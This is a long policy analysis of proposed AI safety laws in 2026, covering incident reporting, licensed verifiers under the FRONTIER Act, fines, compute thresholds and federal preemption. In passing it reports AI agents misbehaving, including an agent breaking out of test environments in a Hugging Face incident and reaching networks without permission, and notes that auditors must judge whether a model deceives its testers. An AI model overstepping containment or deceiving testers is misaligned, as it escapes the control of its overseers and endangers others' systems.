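On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. In a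 letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company can have good reasons to punish leaks of sensitive information, even to an evaluator it trusts. But if Korbak's account is accurate, the case exposes a gap in SB 53. METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI, so the act doesn't protect employees who tell METR about a danger. A legislature could extend protection to disclosures made to approved evaluators, with rules for handling trade secrets. Otherwise, the employees who work most closely with outside investigators will have to rely on their employer's permission.

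### Too many reports, or too few

Companies that fear penalties may report everything, which could make the serious cases hard to find. For example, after European privacy law began requiring companies to report data breaches within 72 hours, Britain's data regulator received about 500 calls a week, and about a third of them were about breaches that did not need reporting. AI agents also misbehave often. METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

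There are few frontier developers, however, and a competent office could handle 80 incidents from one of the largest. Developers could also log minor incidents and send a summary every few months, reporting only the worst immediately. METR wants companies to keep such logs and investigate the most serious cases, ideally with independent researchers. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple early notice, followed by a thorough report once the company has dealt with the problem.

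Legal exposure is a harder problem. If a company's duty to report begins only when it discovers an incident, it can avoid reporting by not looking, and its lawyers may prefer that nobody investigate too closely. OpenAI's technical report describes some of the outside experts in its investigation as "retained to assist counsel", an arrangement that American companies often use to keep findings confidential in court. OpenAI still published a long account, but a developer that expected a lawsuit like Bonta's might not publish one.

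A law could require a minimum amount of monitoring so that a company can't escape its duty to report by staying ignorant. To protect candor, it could also bar the state from using a prompt report as evidence against the company that filed it, while still letting prosecutors gather their own evidence. Prosecutors might find it harder to build cases, though, since they would have to show that their evidence did not come from the report.

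Unclear definitions make both problems worse. A cautious company will report too much and a less scrupulous one will report too little, and both can defend their choice. Words such as "deception" and "loss of control" invite arguments about what an agent intended. A rule based on events that staff can observe, such as an agent reaching a network or another organization's system without permission, would be easier to apply. It would have covered the Hugging Face attack and probably the warning in May. It would miss other dangers, so officials would need the power to update the list of events.

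### Confidential reporting in aviation

In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had almost hit the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The United States then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots, controllers and mechanics send confidential accounts of near misses.

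NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US aviation since 1976, because aviation workers were reluctant to confess mistakes to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA, which does not regulate airlines, removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Airlines must still report accidents to the authorities, so confidential reporting supplements the compulsory system.

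An AI version of the aviation reporting system could let engineers report near misses to a body such as AISI or the US center, neither of which can fine a developer. The staff who saw the warnings in May or June 2026 could have used it without accusing their employer of breaking the law. Reports would be harder to keep confidential than in aviation because there are only a few frontier developers. Readers could probably guess which company had run a test with 1,200 agents, and the company could probably guess who had reported it. The body might therefore have to combine several incidents before publishing anything, and warn other developers privately when the danger was urgent.

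## Auditors, penalties and orders to correct

A legal duty to report, publish or submit a model for testing achieves little unless someone can discover a breach and act on it. California leaves both jobs to its attorney general. Illinois will add a yearly outside audit from 2028. Members of both parties in Congress have proposed a more ambitious system, in which government-licensed private organizations check developers and officials act on the findings. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, but successive versions gave officials more power over a company that fails a check.

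### Licensed verifiers in the June draft

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft dated 2 June 2026, would have the US center license "independent verification organizations", or verifiers. An applicant would submit a plan for its tests and methods. The center could grant a license only if it found the applicant independent of the AI industry and every part of the plan adequate. Within a year of the law's enactment, each large developer would have to hire a licensed verifier, which would then report every six months. The developer would choose the verifier and presumably pay it.

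The verifier would check whether the developer obeys the law and follows its own safety framework, much as an ordinary auditor would. It would also judge whether the framework and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The draft defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. There is no agreed way to weigh better software and faster research against a small chance of mass death. Two competent verifiers could therefore reach opposite conclusions, and a developer that picks its own verifier can choose the more optimistic one.

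The rules on access are stronger. A verifier could ask for unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff. The company could impose narrow security restrictions, but the verifier would have to describe any important limit in its report. OpenAI kept the May warnings out of METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Under the draft, a verifier that needed the May records could have demanded them, and a refusal could have cost OpenAI up to $1 million a day.

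If the verifier finds a weakness, it recommends corrections in a report to the center. The developer has 30 days after the audit to tell the center how it has responded or intends to respond, and must attach the verifier's signed opinion on whether that is enough. Two weeks later, the developer must tell the verifier in writing what action, if any, it has taken. Between audits, a verifier that decides an earlier favorable finding no longer holds has seven days to inform the center. It also has seven days to alert the US attorney general if a developer's breach of the audit rules poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

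The draft does not clearly empower the center to order a developer to fix a known weakness. It lists fines for failing to hire a verifier, refusing access, skipping the post-audit report or lying in it, but not for leaving such a weakness unfixed. The center could write rules on when a correction is mandatory, and the attorney general could ask a court to enforce them. But another clause bars governments from using what companies share with the center to regulate them, which might hinder enforcement. A developer could argue that this clause protects its post-audit report, even though the draft also requires the center to refer problems to prosecutors.

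The timetable is also tight. The Commerce Secretary would have 60 days to set up the center and three more months to appoint a director, which could leave about seven months to write the rules, license verifiers and complete the first hirings. The audit duty would expire three years after enactment, so a developer would undergo about five audits at most. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, still considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws.

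### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, turned the draft's rules for developers into a bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). They introduced it on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill moves the licensing of verifiers from the US center to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The center could therefore keep testing models by agreement without also regulating the companies that supply them.

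The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes two levels of checking. Large developers would undergo a yearly audit of their compliance with the act. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. The verifier could see unredacted material at any time.

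Developers would publish the yearly audit with redactions. The verifiers' assessments would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), so the public would learn whether a company had followed its own rules, but perhaps not whether the verifier thought those rules were adequate. The bill partly makes up for this by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. By contrast, an auditor under California's SB 53 could check only whether a company had followed its own rules, even if they were weak.

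Breaches would cost up to $1 million per violation per day, as in the June draft. The bill's main addition is an emergency power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and could be renewed only with a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so willfully would be a crime.

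This leaves a wide gap between a recommendation and an emergency. The bill sets much the same high threshold for a catastrophe as SB 53. A verifier might find that a company's test environments leak, as OpenAI's did, without being able to say that a disaster on that scale was imminent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the bill's four triggers for reporting an incident require no harm, but concludes that the government could "still only act on large events". In the Hugging Face case, officials might have received a report after the June alert without having the power to keep the tests stopped. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models and pushed for a committee session in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

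The emergency power would also restrain the government. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so a department that wanted to repeat June's export directive against Anthropic would have to give a different reason. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October with a similar feature. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, it would in effect have made the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. Developers may well prefer a single authority subject to deadlines and court review to several authorities without those limits.

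### The proposals of November

On 19 November Trahan published revisions to the FRONTIER Act that address both of its main weaknesses. Developers would be assigned evaluators instead of choosing their own, and officials could issue corrective orders without waiting for an emergency. The revisions would also create an Office of AI Security whose head the Senate must confirm. In the July bill, the Commerce Secretary alone would have appointed the Under Secretary. Confirmation lets senators question a nominee's ties to the industry, but it can also leave the post vacant for months, which would slow the office's use of its new powers.

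The same day, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and let the government stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger". Maloy, a Utah Republican, says it brings in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Beyer says the three are still asking experts for advice on the text.

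Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a longer list of measures in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the labs, and a government power to block risky training. He also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Most congressional proposals concentrate on safeguards and dangerous models, while Amodei's would also limit how fast one generation of models can produce another.

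| Proposal | Who checks the developer | What can follow a bad finding | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Licensed verifier that the developer chooses | Recommendations, referral to prosecutors | Discussion draft; the FRONTIER Act took over much of its frontier section |
| FRONTIER Act | Auditor; also a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Fines; emergency orders | Introduced in July and sent to two House committees; not law |
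| Trahan's revisions | Assigned evaluator | Corrective orders as well | Proposed changes; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Outside evaluator | Civil penalties; emergency power | Outline; bill text to come |
| Amodei's proposal | Outside testers and evaluators inside the labs | Government can block risky training | Essay |

Like the bills to codify the center, the FRONTIER Act will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then. California may act before Congress does. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that on 18 November the state published recommendations for baseline safety standards that it would set. The recommendations, too, would allow emergency shutdowns.

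Bank supervision shows why a corrective order matters even when the inspectors are good. American regulators station examiners in the largest banks, much as Amodei would place evaluators in AI labs. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had seen many of the weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough to get them fixed. An evaluator inside an AI company could also find problems and be unable to get them fixed.

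### Auditors who need their clients

An auditor that depends on a company for income has a reason not to upset that company. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from consulting for it. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the following year. Congress responded by restricting the consulting that auditors may sell to their clients and creating a public board to inspect auditors. But companies still choose and pay their auditors.

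Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested the alternative in a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under this system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

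The experiment supports Trahan's move to assigned evaluators, but it changed several things at once, so it can't show how much assignment alone achieves. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the adequacy of an AI company's safeguards. But some parts of an AI audit could be rechecked, such as whether a company ran a promised test or whether an agent could reach the internet from a supposedly closed system. The June draft would let the center order an additional audit to reproduce a verifier's findings.

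The two earlier texts include measures against conflicts of interest but still let developers choose their verifiers. Under the June draft, verifiers would disclose their funding, and the center could revoke a verifier's license if it lost its independence or approved a model whose risks turned out to be unacceptable. The FRONTIER Act adds a yearly report on verifiers' independence from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. These measures would help against an auditor that owns shares in its client, but would do less about an honest firm that knows a severe report could lose it one of very few customers. The bill still goes further than September's White House accord, which lets companies choose their auditors without any licensing.

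An administration that assigns evaluators could send a hostile one to a company it dislikes and a lenient one to a company it favors. That is a real concern after the US center lost a director in April, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. Choosing at random from a list of qualified evaluators would reduce the risk, provided the list is long enough.

There may not be enough qualified, independent auditors. The people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them, hold shares in those companies or hope to join one. A strict independence rule excludes many of them, while a loose one undermines the audit. Several developers with six-monthly audits would also need evaluators at about the same time, in addition to those needed for the tests that governments want before each release. Large accounting firms have enough staff to check records and procedures,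 but few of those staff can judge whether a model is deceiving its testers.

The FRONTIER Act would let a verifier subcontract specialized work while remaining fully responsible for the result. An accounting firm could check the company's records and hire a small research group to examine the model. This makes better use of scarce experts, although the lead firm has to know enough to notice when a subcontractor is wrong. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, one of the bill's own supporters asks for "clarifying some of the auditing provisions".

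To attract verifiers, both texts also protect them from lawsuits. No ordinary firm could insure itself against a catastrophe that killed thousands of people. Under the June draft, victims could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by its willful misconduct, and a verifier that had followed the rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct. The drafters borrowed this from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products, and one passage still refers to a "covered countermeasure administered to" the victim. The protection goes too far if it frees verifiers from liability for careless work. A cap on damages, or protection only for verifiers that met a standard of reasonable care, would still let firms enter the market.

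### An industry body to police itself

People around the Super Intelligence Force have raised another option, an industry body that would write safety standards and police its own members. It could build on the September accord, under which the companies already meet regularly to set standards. The body could probably start sooner than a federal office, pay higher salaries and revise its rules without waiting for Congress.

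The model comes from finance. In 1938 Congress allowed securities brokers to form associations that would regulate them under government supervision. The current association, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), is a private nonprofit that oversees more than 3,000 firms and is funded by their fees and fines. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. Unlike a voluntary club, it has mandatory membership for almost any firm that sells securities to the public, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

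FINRA and its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, have a mixed record. They have removed many dishonest brokers and inspected far more firms than the SEC could have managed alone. But in the early 1990s the association was too close to the dealers it regulated, and it failed to act while dealers on the Nasdaq stock market kept the gap between buying and selling prices artificially wide, at their customers' expense. Two economists noticed the pattern in trading data. In 1996 the SEC censured the association for neglecting enforcement and made it promise to spend an extra $100 million on supervision over five years.

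FINRA also inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud. The SEC missed it too, despite detailed warnings from an outside analyst. Government regulators are not necessarily better at finding wrongdoing, but a government supervisor could at least correct the association's failure over Nasdaq.

An AI body would be more vulnerable to capture than FINRA. It might have six or seven important members, each paying a large share of its budget, and would find it hard to expel one. Unless the law made membership compulsory, a company facing a severe penalty could leave. The American nuclear industry is a closer comparison in size. Its operators founded an institute in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, to inspect one another's plants. The institute has a good reputation, but it criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with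 little effect. The owner replaced its leaders only after the government shut the plant down in 1987.

An industry body could help by writing technical standards and sharing expertise, but a public authority would need to approve the standards, see the inspection results and be able to stop a member that ignored the standards. Congress would then have to create much of the public oversight that the industry body was supposed to make unnecessary.

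### How large a fine has to be

A company that cares only about money gains by complying when

*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance that an authority catches and punishes the breach, *F* is the penalty, and *G* is what the company gains from the breach. An audit raises *p* and a legislature can raise *F*. Doubling either one has the same effect on the sum.

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in its securities filing of 2 November. That is about $128,000 a minute, so the maximum fine equals about eight minutes of revenue.

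The European Union can fine the makers of the most capable models up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A percentage limit tracks a company's size much better than a fixed one, but it lags behind a fast-growing company because the EU calculates it from the previous financial year's revenue. At the rate of Anthropic's latest third quarter, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion. At the rate of its third quarter of 2025, when revenue was $1.4 billion, it would be only about $170 million.

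If a safeguard delayed a release by a week, and the delay cost a company of Anthropic's size 1% of that week's revenue, skipping the safeguard would gain the company about $13 million. The 1% is illustrative. The table shows how likely punishment would have to be for the maximum fine to outweigh that gain, assuming one violation lasting 30 days.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Chance of punishment needed |
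|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | Impossible: even certain punishment is too cheap |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary breach | $30 million | 43% |
| EU, based on revenue at the 2025 rate | $170 million | 8% |
| EU, based on revenue at the 2026 rate | $2 billion | 0.6% |

Better audits could make the FRONTIER Act's fines effective. A resident verifier might well discover half of all breaches, which would be enough in this example if punishment followed. SB 53's fine would be too small in this example even if *p* were 100%. The companies most likely to be tempted to break the rules are also the ones for which $1 million matters least.

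The sum leaves out several things that make a breach more expensive. If a court counted 80 violations, SB 53's limit would rise to $80 million, which is still only about ten hours of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. New York will allow up to $3 million for each violation after the first. A lawsuit under another law can cost more than the fine. In the Hugging Face case, California's attorney general wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, which would reduce *G* as well as adding a penalty. Business customers may also leave a company they no longer trust, but only if they hear about the breach, which is a good reason to publish audit results.

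Other omissions have the opposite effect. Courts rarely impose the maximum penalty, and they may take years to impose any penalty. A manager rushing to release a model may also give less weight to a penalty that a successor will have to deal with.

An order can cost a company far more than a fine. If a 45-day suspension removed a model that brought in a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, the company would lose about $830 million at the third-quarter rate and would also lose ground to competitors. A credible power to issue orders could therefore deter breaches even if officials rarely used it. The potential losses are also why companies worry about who would hold that power.

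### When an order becomes a license

A licensing system makes a company wait for official approval, while a system of orders lets it go ahead until an official stops it. The difference shrinks if officials can intervene at any time for vague reasons, because a careful company will then ask for their approval first. Something like this happened in July, when officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, even though no statute required the company to seek permission. Some legislators have also considered actual licensing. A 2025 Senate bill (text on Congress.wiki) would have had officials recommend "certification procedures, licensing requirements, and regulatory oversight structures" after a period of testing.

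The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would be hard to use this way because the Secretary must state the evidence, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them, and each order expires. Their weak point is the trigger for issuing them. Bureau of AI objects that the recent proposals assume someone can recognize an imminent catastrophe, but don't specify what evidence would count or whether anyone has practiced a shutdown. If the trigger is vague, officials could wait too long out of timidity or interfere too often out of ambition.

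Corrective orders need a lower threshold than emergency orders, since they are meant to fix problems before they become emergencies. Their use would be easier to limit if each order had to name a specific breach, such as a failure to meet a minimum requirement for containing agents in tests. The company could choose how to fix the breach by a deadline, and could appeal to a court. Officials would then have no general power to decide which models are acceptable. However, they also could not act against a new danger that the minimum requirements did not cover, unless it was grave enough for an emergency order.

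The power to block risky training that Amodei proposes is closer to licensing, because officials would have to judge a model that does not yet exist. His proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would leave them less discretion, since the delay would be the same for every company. Someone would still have to decide whether a new model is "much stronger" than the last one, and the developer would usually have the best evidence.

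## Who is covered: thresholds, foreign developers and state law

Audits, reports and fines apply only to companies that a law defines as frontier developers. Legislators want a definition that covers only the few companies whose models could cause a catastrophe. Nobody can measure that danger before a model exists, so the laws instead use the amount of computing that went into training the model and the company's revenue or spending.

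### How the laws draw the line

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to build a model. The American laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. About 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common type since 2023, would take 100 days to perform that many operations if they ran at 40% of their top speed. Renting the chips for that long at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $140 million.

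| Law or proposal | Training compute | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Above 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year for the heavier duties |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Above 10²⁵ | No test |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Above 10²⁶ | Revenue above $50 million for any duty, above $500 million for the heavier ones |
| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | Above 10²⁶ | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion for a framework and audit; above $5 billion and at least $10 billion for a licensed verifier |

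President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced the American threshold, when no model on the market had reached it. According to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In May 2026, CSIS found only three models above it on Epoch's list, and about 15 more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The list probably misses some, because companies seldom publish their training compute. Anthropic had already issued a compliance framework, although none of the three models was its own.

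Training compute is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is. A company can train a small model on a large one's answers, a technique called distillation, and get much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. Newer reasoning models also do much of their computing when they answer a question, and a training threshold doesn't count that. Maldonado therefore wants the US center to write a definition based on what models can do. But a developer would have to test a model to learn whether such a law applied, whereas it can estimate training compute in advance. LawAI, a research group that studies AI law, recommends using compute as a first filter and capability tests as a complement.

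The European Union comes closest to that combination. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can add a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, and it can also change the threshold. California's technology department reviews the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If a model below the thresholds turned out to be dangerous, they would have to ask Congress to change the law.

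California's revenue test counts all of a company's revenue, including income unrelated to AI, as Out of Control's *More on SB 53* points out. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* reports a worry that companies will arrange their operations to stay under $500 million. Putting the model in a small subsidiary, the simplest way to do that, would not work because the law also counts affiliates' revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

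### Three developers under the same rules

Three invented companies show how much the choice of test matters. The first is a large American developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue. It has spent $30 billion on AI over three years and has several models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations each. The second is an American start-up that has spent $1.5 billion over three years on one model, also above 10²⁶ operations, and has earned $20 million in total. The third is a Chinese company with $300 million in yearly revenue that has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and published the weights.

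| | State laws | June draft | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large American developer | All duties | All duties | All duties, including a licensed verifier | All duties |
| Start-up | A report with each release; incident reports | None | A report with each release; incident reports | All duties, if it offers the model in Europe |
| Chinese open-weight developer | None | None | None | All duties, if it offers the model in Europe |

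The American rules treat the start-up lightly, although its model may be as dangerous as the large company's. A company with low revenue can also have plenty of money. In 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, which had no product, at $32 billion. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by counting spending as well as revenue. Once the start-up's revenue over three years passed $50 million, it would have to publish a framework and hire an auditor. California would not require a framework until the start-up earned more than $500 million in a single year.

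The Chinese developer escapes the American rules because of the compute line, even before anyone asks whether an American court could reach it. DeepSeek's V3, the base for the R1 model that alarmed American investors in January 2025, is a real example. Training takes about six operations for each parameter in use and each token, or fragment of text. DeepSeek reported 37 billion such parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, so V3 took about

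6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

or a third of the European line and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek has since released stronger models, and Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* counts its V4 as a frontier model. An early version of New York's law covered distilled models, partly out of concern about R1, but legislators removed that clause. CSIS thinks a Michigan bill may be aimed at models like R1, because it covers any model that cost more than $5 million in computing if the developer spent over $100 million on models in the past year.

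### What compliance costs

Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue, which he attributes to faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and it covers state AI laws in general, not what a frontier developer spends to comply with SB 53.

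The same compliance cost would take up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Suppose, for illustration, that compliance takes 40 specialists at $500,000 each, or $20 million a year. That would be 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, and 4% of revenue for a company just above California's threshold. A company just above the FRONTIER Act's threshold for large developers would have at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and three years of compliance would equal up to 6% of that spending.

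The cost depends heavily on the duty. Publishing a safety framework adds little cost for a company that already has one. Hiring a licensed verifier would add much more, which is a good reason for the FRONTIER Act to require it only of the very largest companies.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies use influence over the rules that bind them for their own benefit. Trump's adviser David Sacks applied the term to Dario Amodei's November proposals, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The usual mechanism is a fixed cost that is negligible for a leading company but significant for a smaller competitor.

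Legislators answer that the thresholds exempt small companies. The Carnegie Endowment describes this as part of SB 53's design, and the California State Assembly says the state raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns. This is a good answer for most start-ups, which will never train a model using 10²⁶ operations. It is weaker for a mid-sized company that has grown enough to threaten the leaders, because it must then do the same paperwork with a much smaller staff. Tiered duties reduce that problem but don't remove it.

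Sacks had made a more specific complaint in October, when he wrote that Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and questioned whether 10²⁵ operations was still the frontier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). At that threshold, the computing in the earlier example would cost about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford. His argument is strong against a low compute threshold with no revenue test, as in Europe, but weak against the state laws. Sacks, a venture capitalist, also doubts that rules are needed at all. In September he said that safety was up to developers and that fears about AI were "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

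The FRONTIER Act adds together the compute used for a model's original training and any later fine-tuning. It is therefore unclear whether a start-up that slightly modifies another company's huge open-weight model would count as having trained a frontier model itself. Congress could avoid this uncertainty by copying European guidelines, which generally hold the modifier responsible only if its changes took more than a third of the original compute.

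Some critics fear the opposite kind of capture, in which the leading companies write rules too weak to restrain themselves. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, gives a possible example of such weak rules in Anthropic's October draft, which would let evaluators certify themselves. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court, which would not have to defer to the department's judgment and would have to weigh the harm to the developer. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

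These are serious weaknesses, and they suit a company that the government had already forced to withdraw two models in June. Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on security and containment failures. After the backlash, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's later proposals were poorly received outside the company.

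### Who backed and who fought the laws

Most large companies did not welcome safety mandates, as they should have if the mandates mainly protected them. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, the stricter California bill of 2024. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic said that after amendments the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, while some of the industry's largest companies put millions into a late campaign against it, according to Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also funded Leading the Future, a political group that targeted the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53.

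Industry support for federal bills has been selective. The Information Technology Industry Council welcomed parts of the June draft, but in Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, its chief executive named research computing, international standards, data center efficiency and the sharing of cyber threat information, not the audits. Khan explains that OpenAI's June proposal to codify the state laws would also bar states from regulating further. This is consistent with companies accepting rules they already follow in exchange for protection from stricter ones, but it does not show that the rules themselves keep competitors out.

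### Whether mandates slow the companies that obey them

Opponents also argue that a mandate slows domestic developers while foreign ones carry on. The strength of this argument depends on the mandate's terms. SB 53 imposes no waiting period, whereas the 45-day wait in Warner's September bill could delay some releases by weeks. China also regulates its developers and has required companies to register public generative AI services since 2023, but its rules focus largely on content.

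Developers kept releasing models quickly after SB 53 took effect, and Anthropic released two in September. This suggests that the law didn't cause a large slowdown, but it doesn't rule out a small one, because nobody knows what schedule Anthropic would have followed without the law. Federal officials caused the year's clearest interruptions, June's export directive against Anthropic and July's request to OpenAI, without any new statute.

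The figures for delayed or withheld releases were 7% in Britain and 11% in the European Union. Britain had no frontier law, so the difference of four percentage points is a better guess at the effect of European rules than the full 11%. The comparison is crude, and the difference must also include the effects of privacy and competition law.

A company would gain little by relocating. New York's law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. A developer that moved from California to Texas would still have to comply to serve customers in New York.

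### What a country can require of foreign developers

Most leading models come from outside Britain and the European Union, so both depend on market access for leverage over foreign developers. The AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever it is based, so a company that will not comply has to leave that market. A developer outside the Union must also appoint a representative inside it.

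Italy has used privacy law to restrict two AI developers' services, which changed the practices of a company that wanted Italian customers but did little about a model that was already public. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it about four weeks later with new privacy notices and controls. In January 2025 the same authority questioned DeepSeek, which replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered a block on DeepSeek's service, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights.

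A country with a valuable market can therefore obtain reports, incident notices and perhaps test access for models sold there. It has little power over a model that a foreign company uses only internally. For open-weight models, it could place duties on the domestic cloud companies that host them and the businesses that build products on them. These duties would affect most ordinary users but not a criminal with a private copy.

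Britain's market is much smaller than the European Union's, so a developer would lose less by leaving. Ministers could reduce that risk by asking for what California and the EU already require. A company that has already written a framework for California and a full risk report for the EU would gain almost nothing by refusing to send them to the British government. A requirement unique to Britain, such as a long test before release, would give developers more reason to leave.

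### Federal law against state law

In the United States, much of the debate is about whether Congress should override the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump tried to curb these laws with Executive Order 14365. A president cannot cancel a state law, so the order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money.

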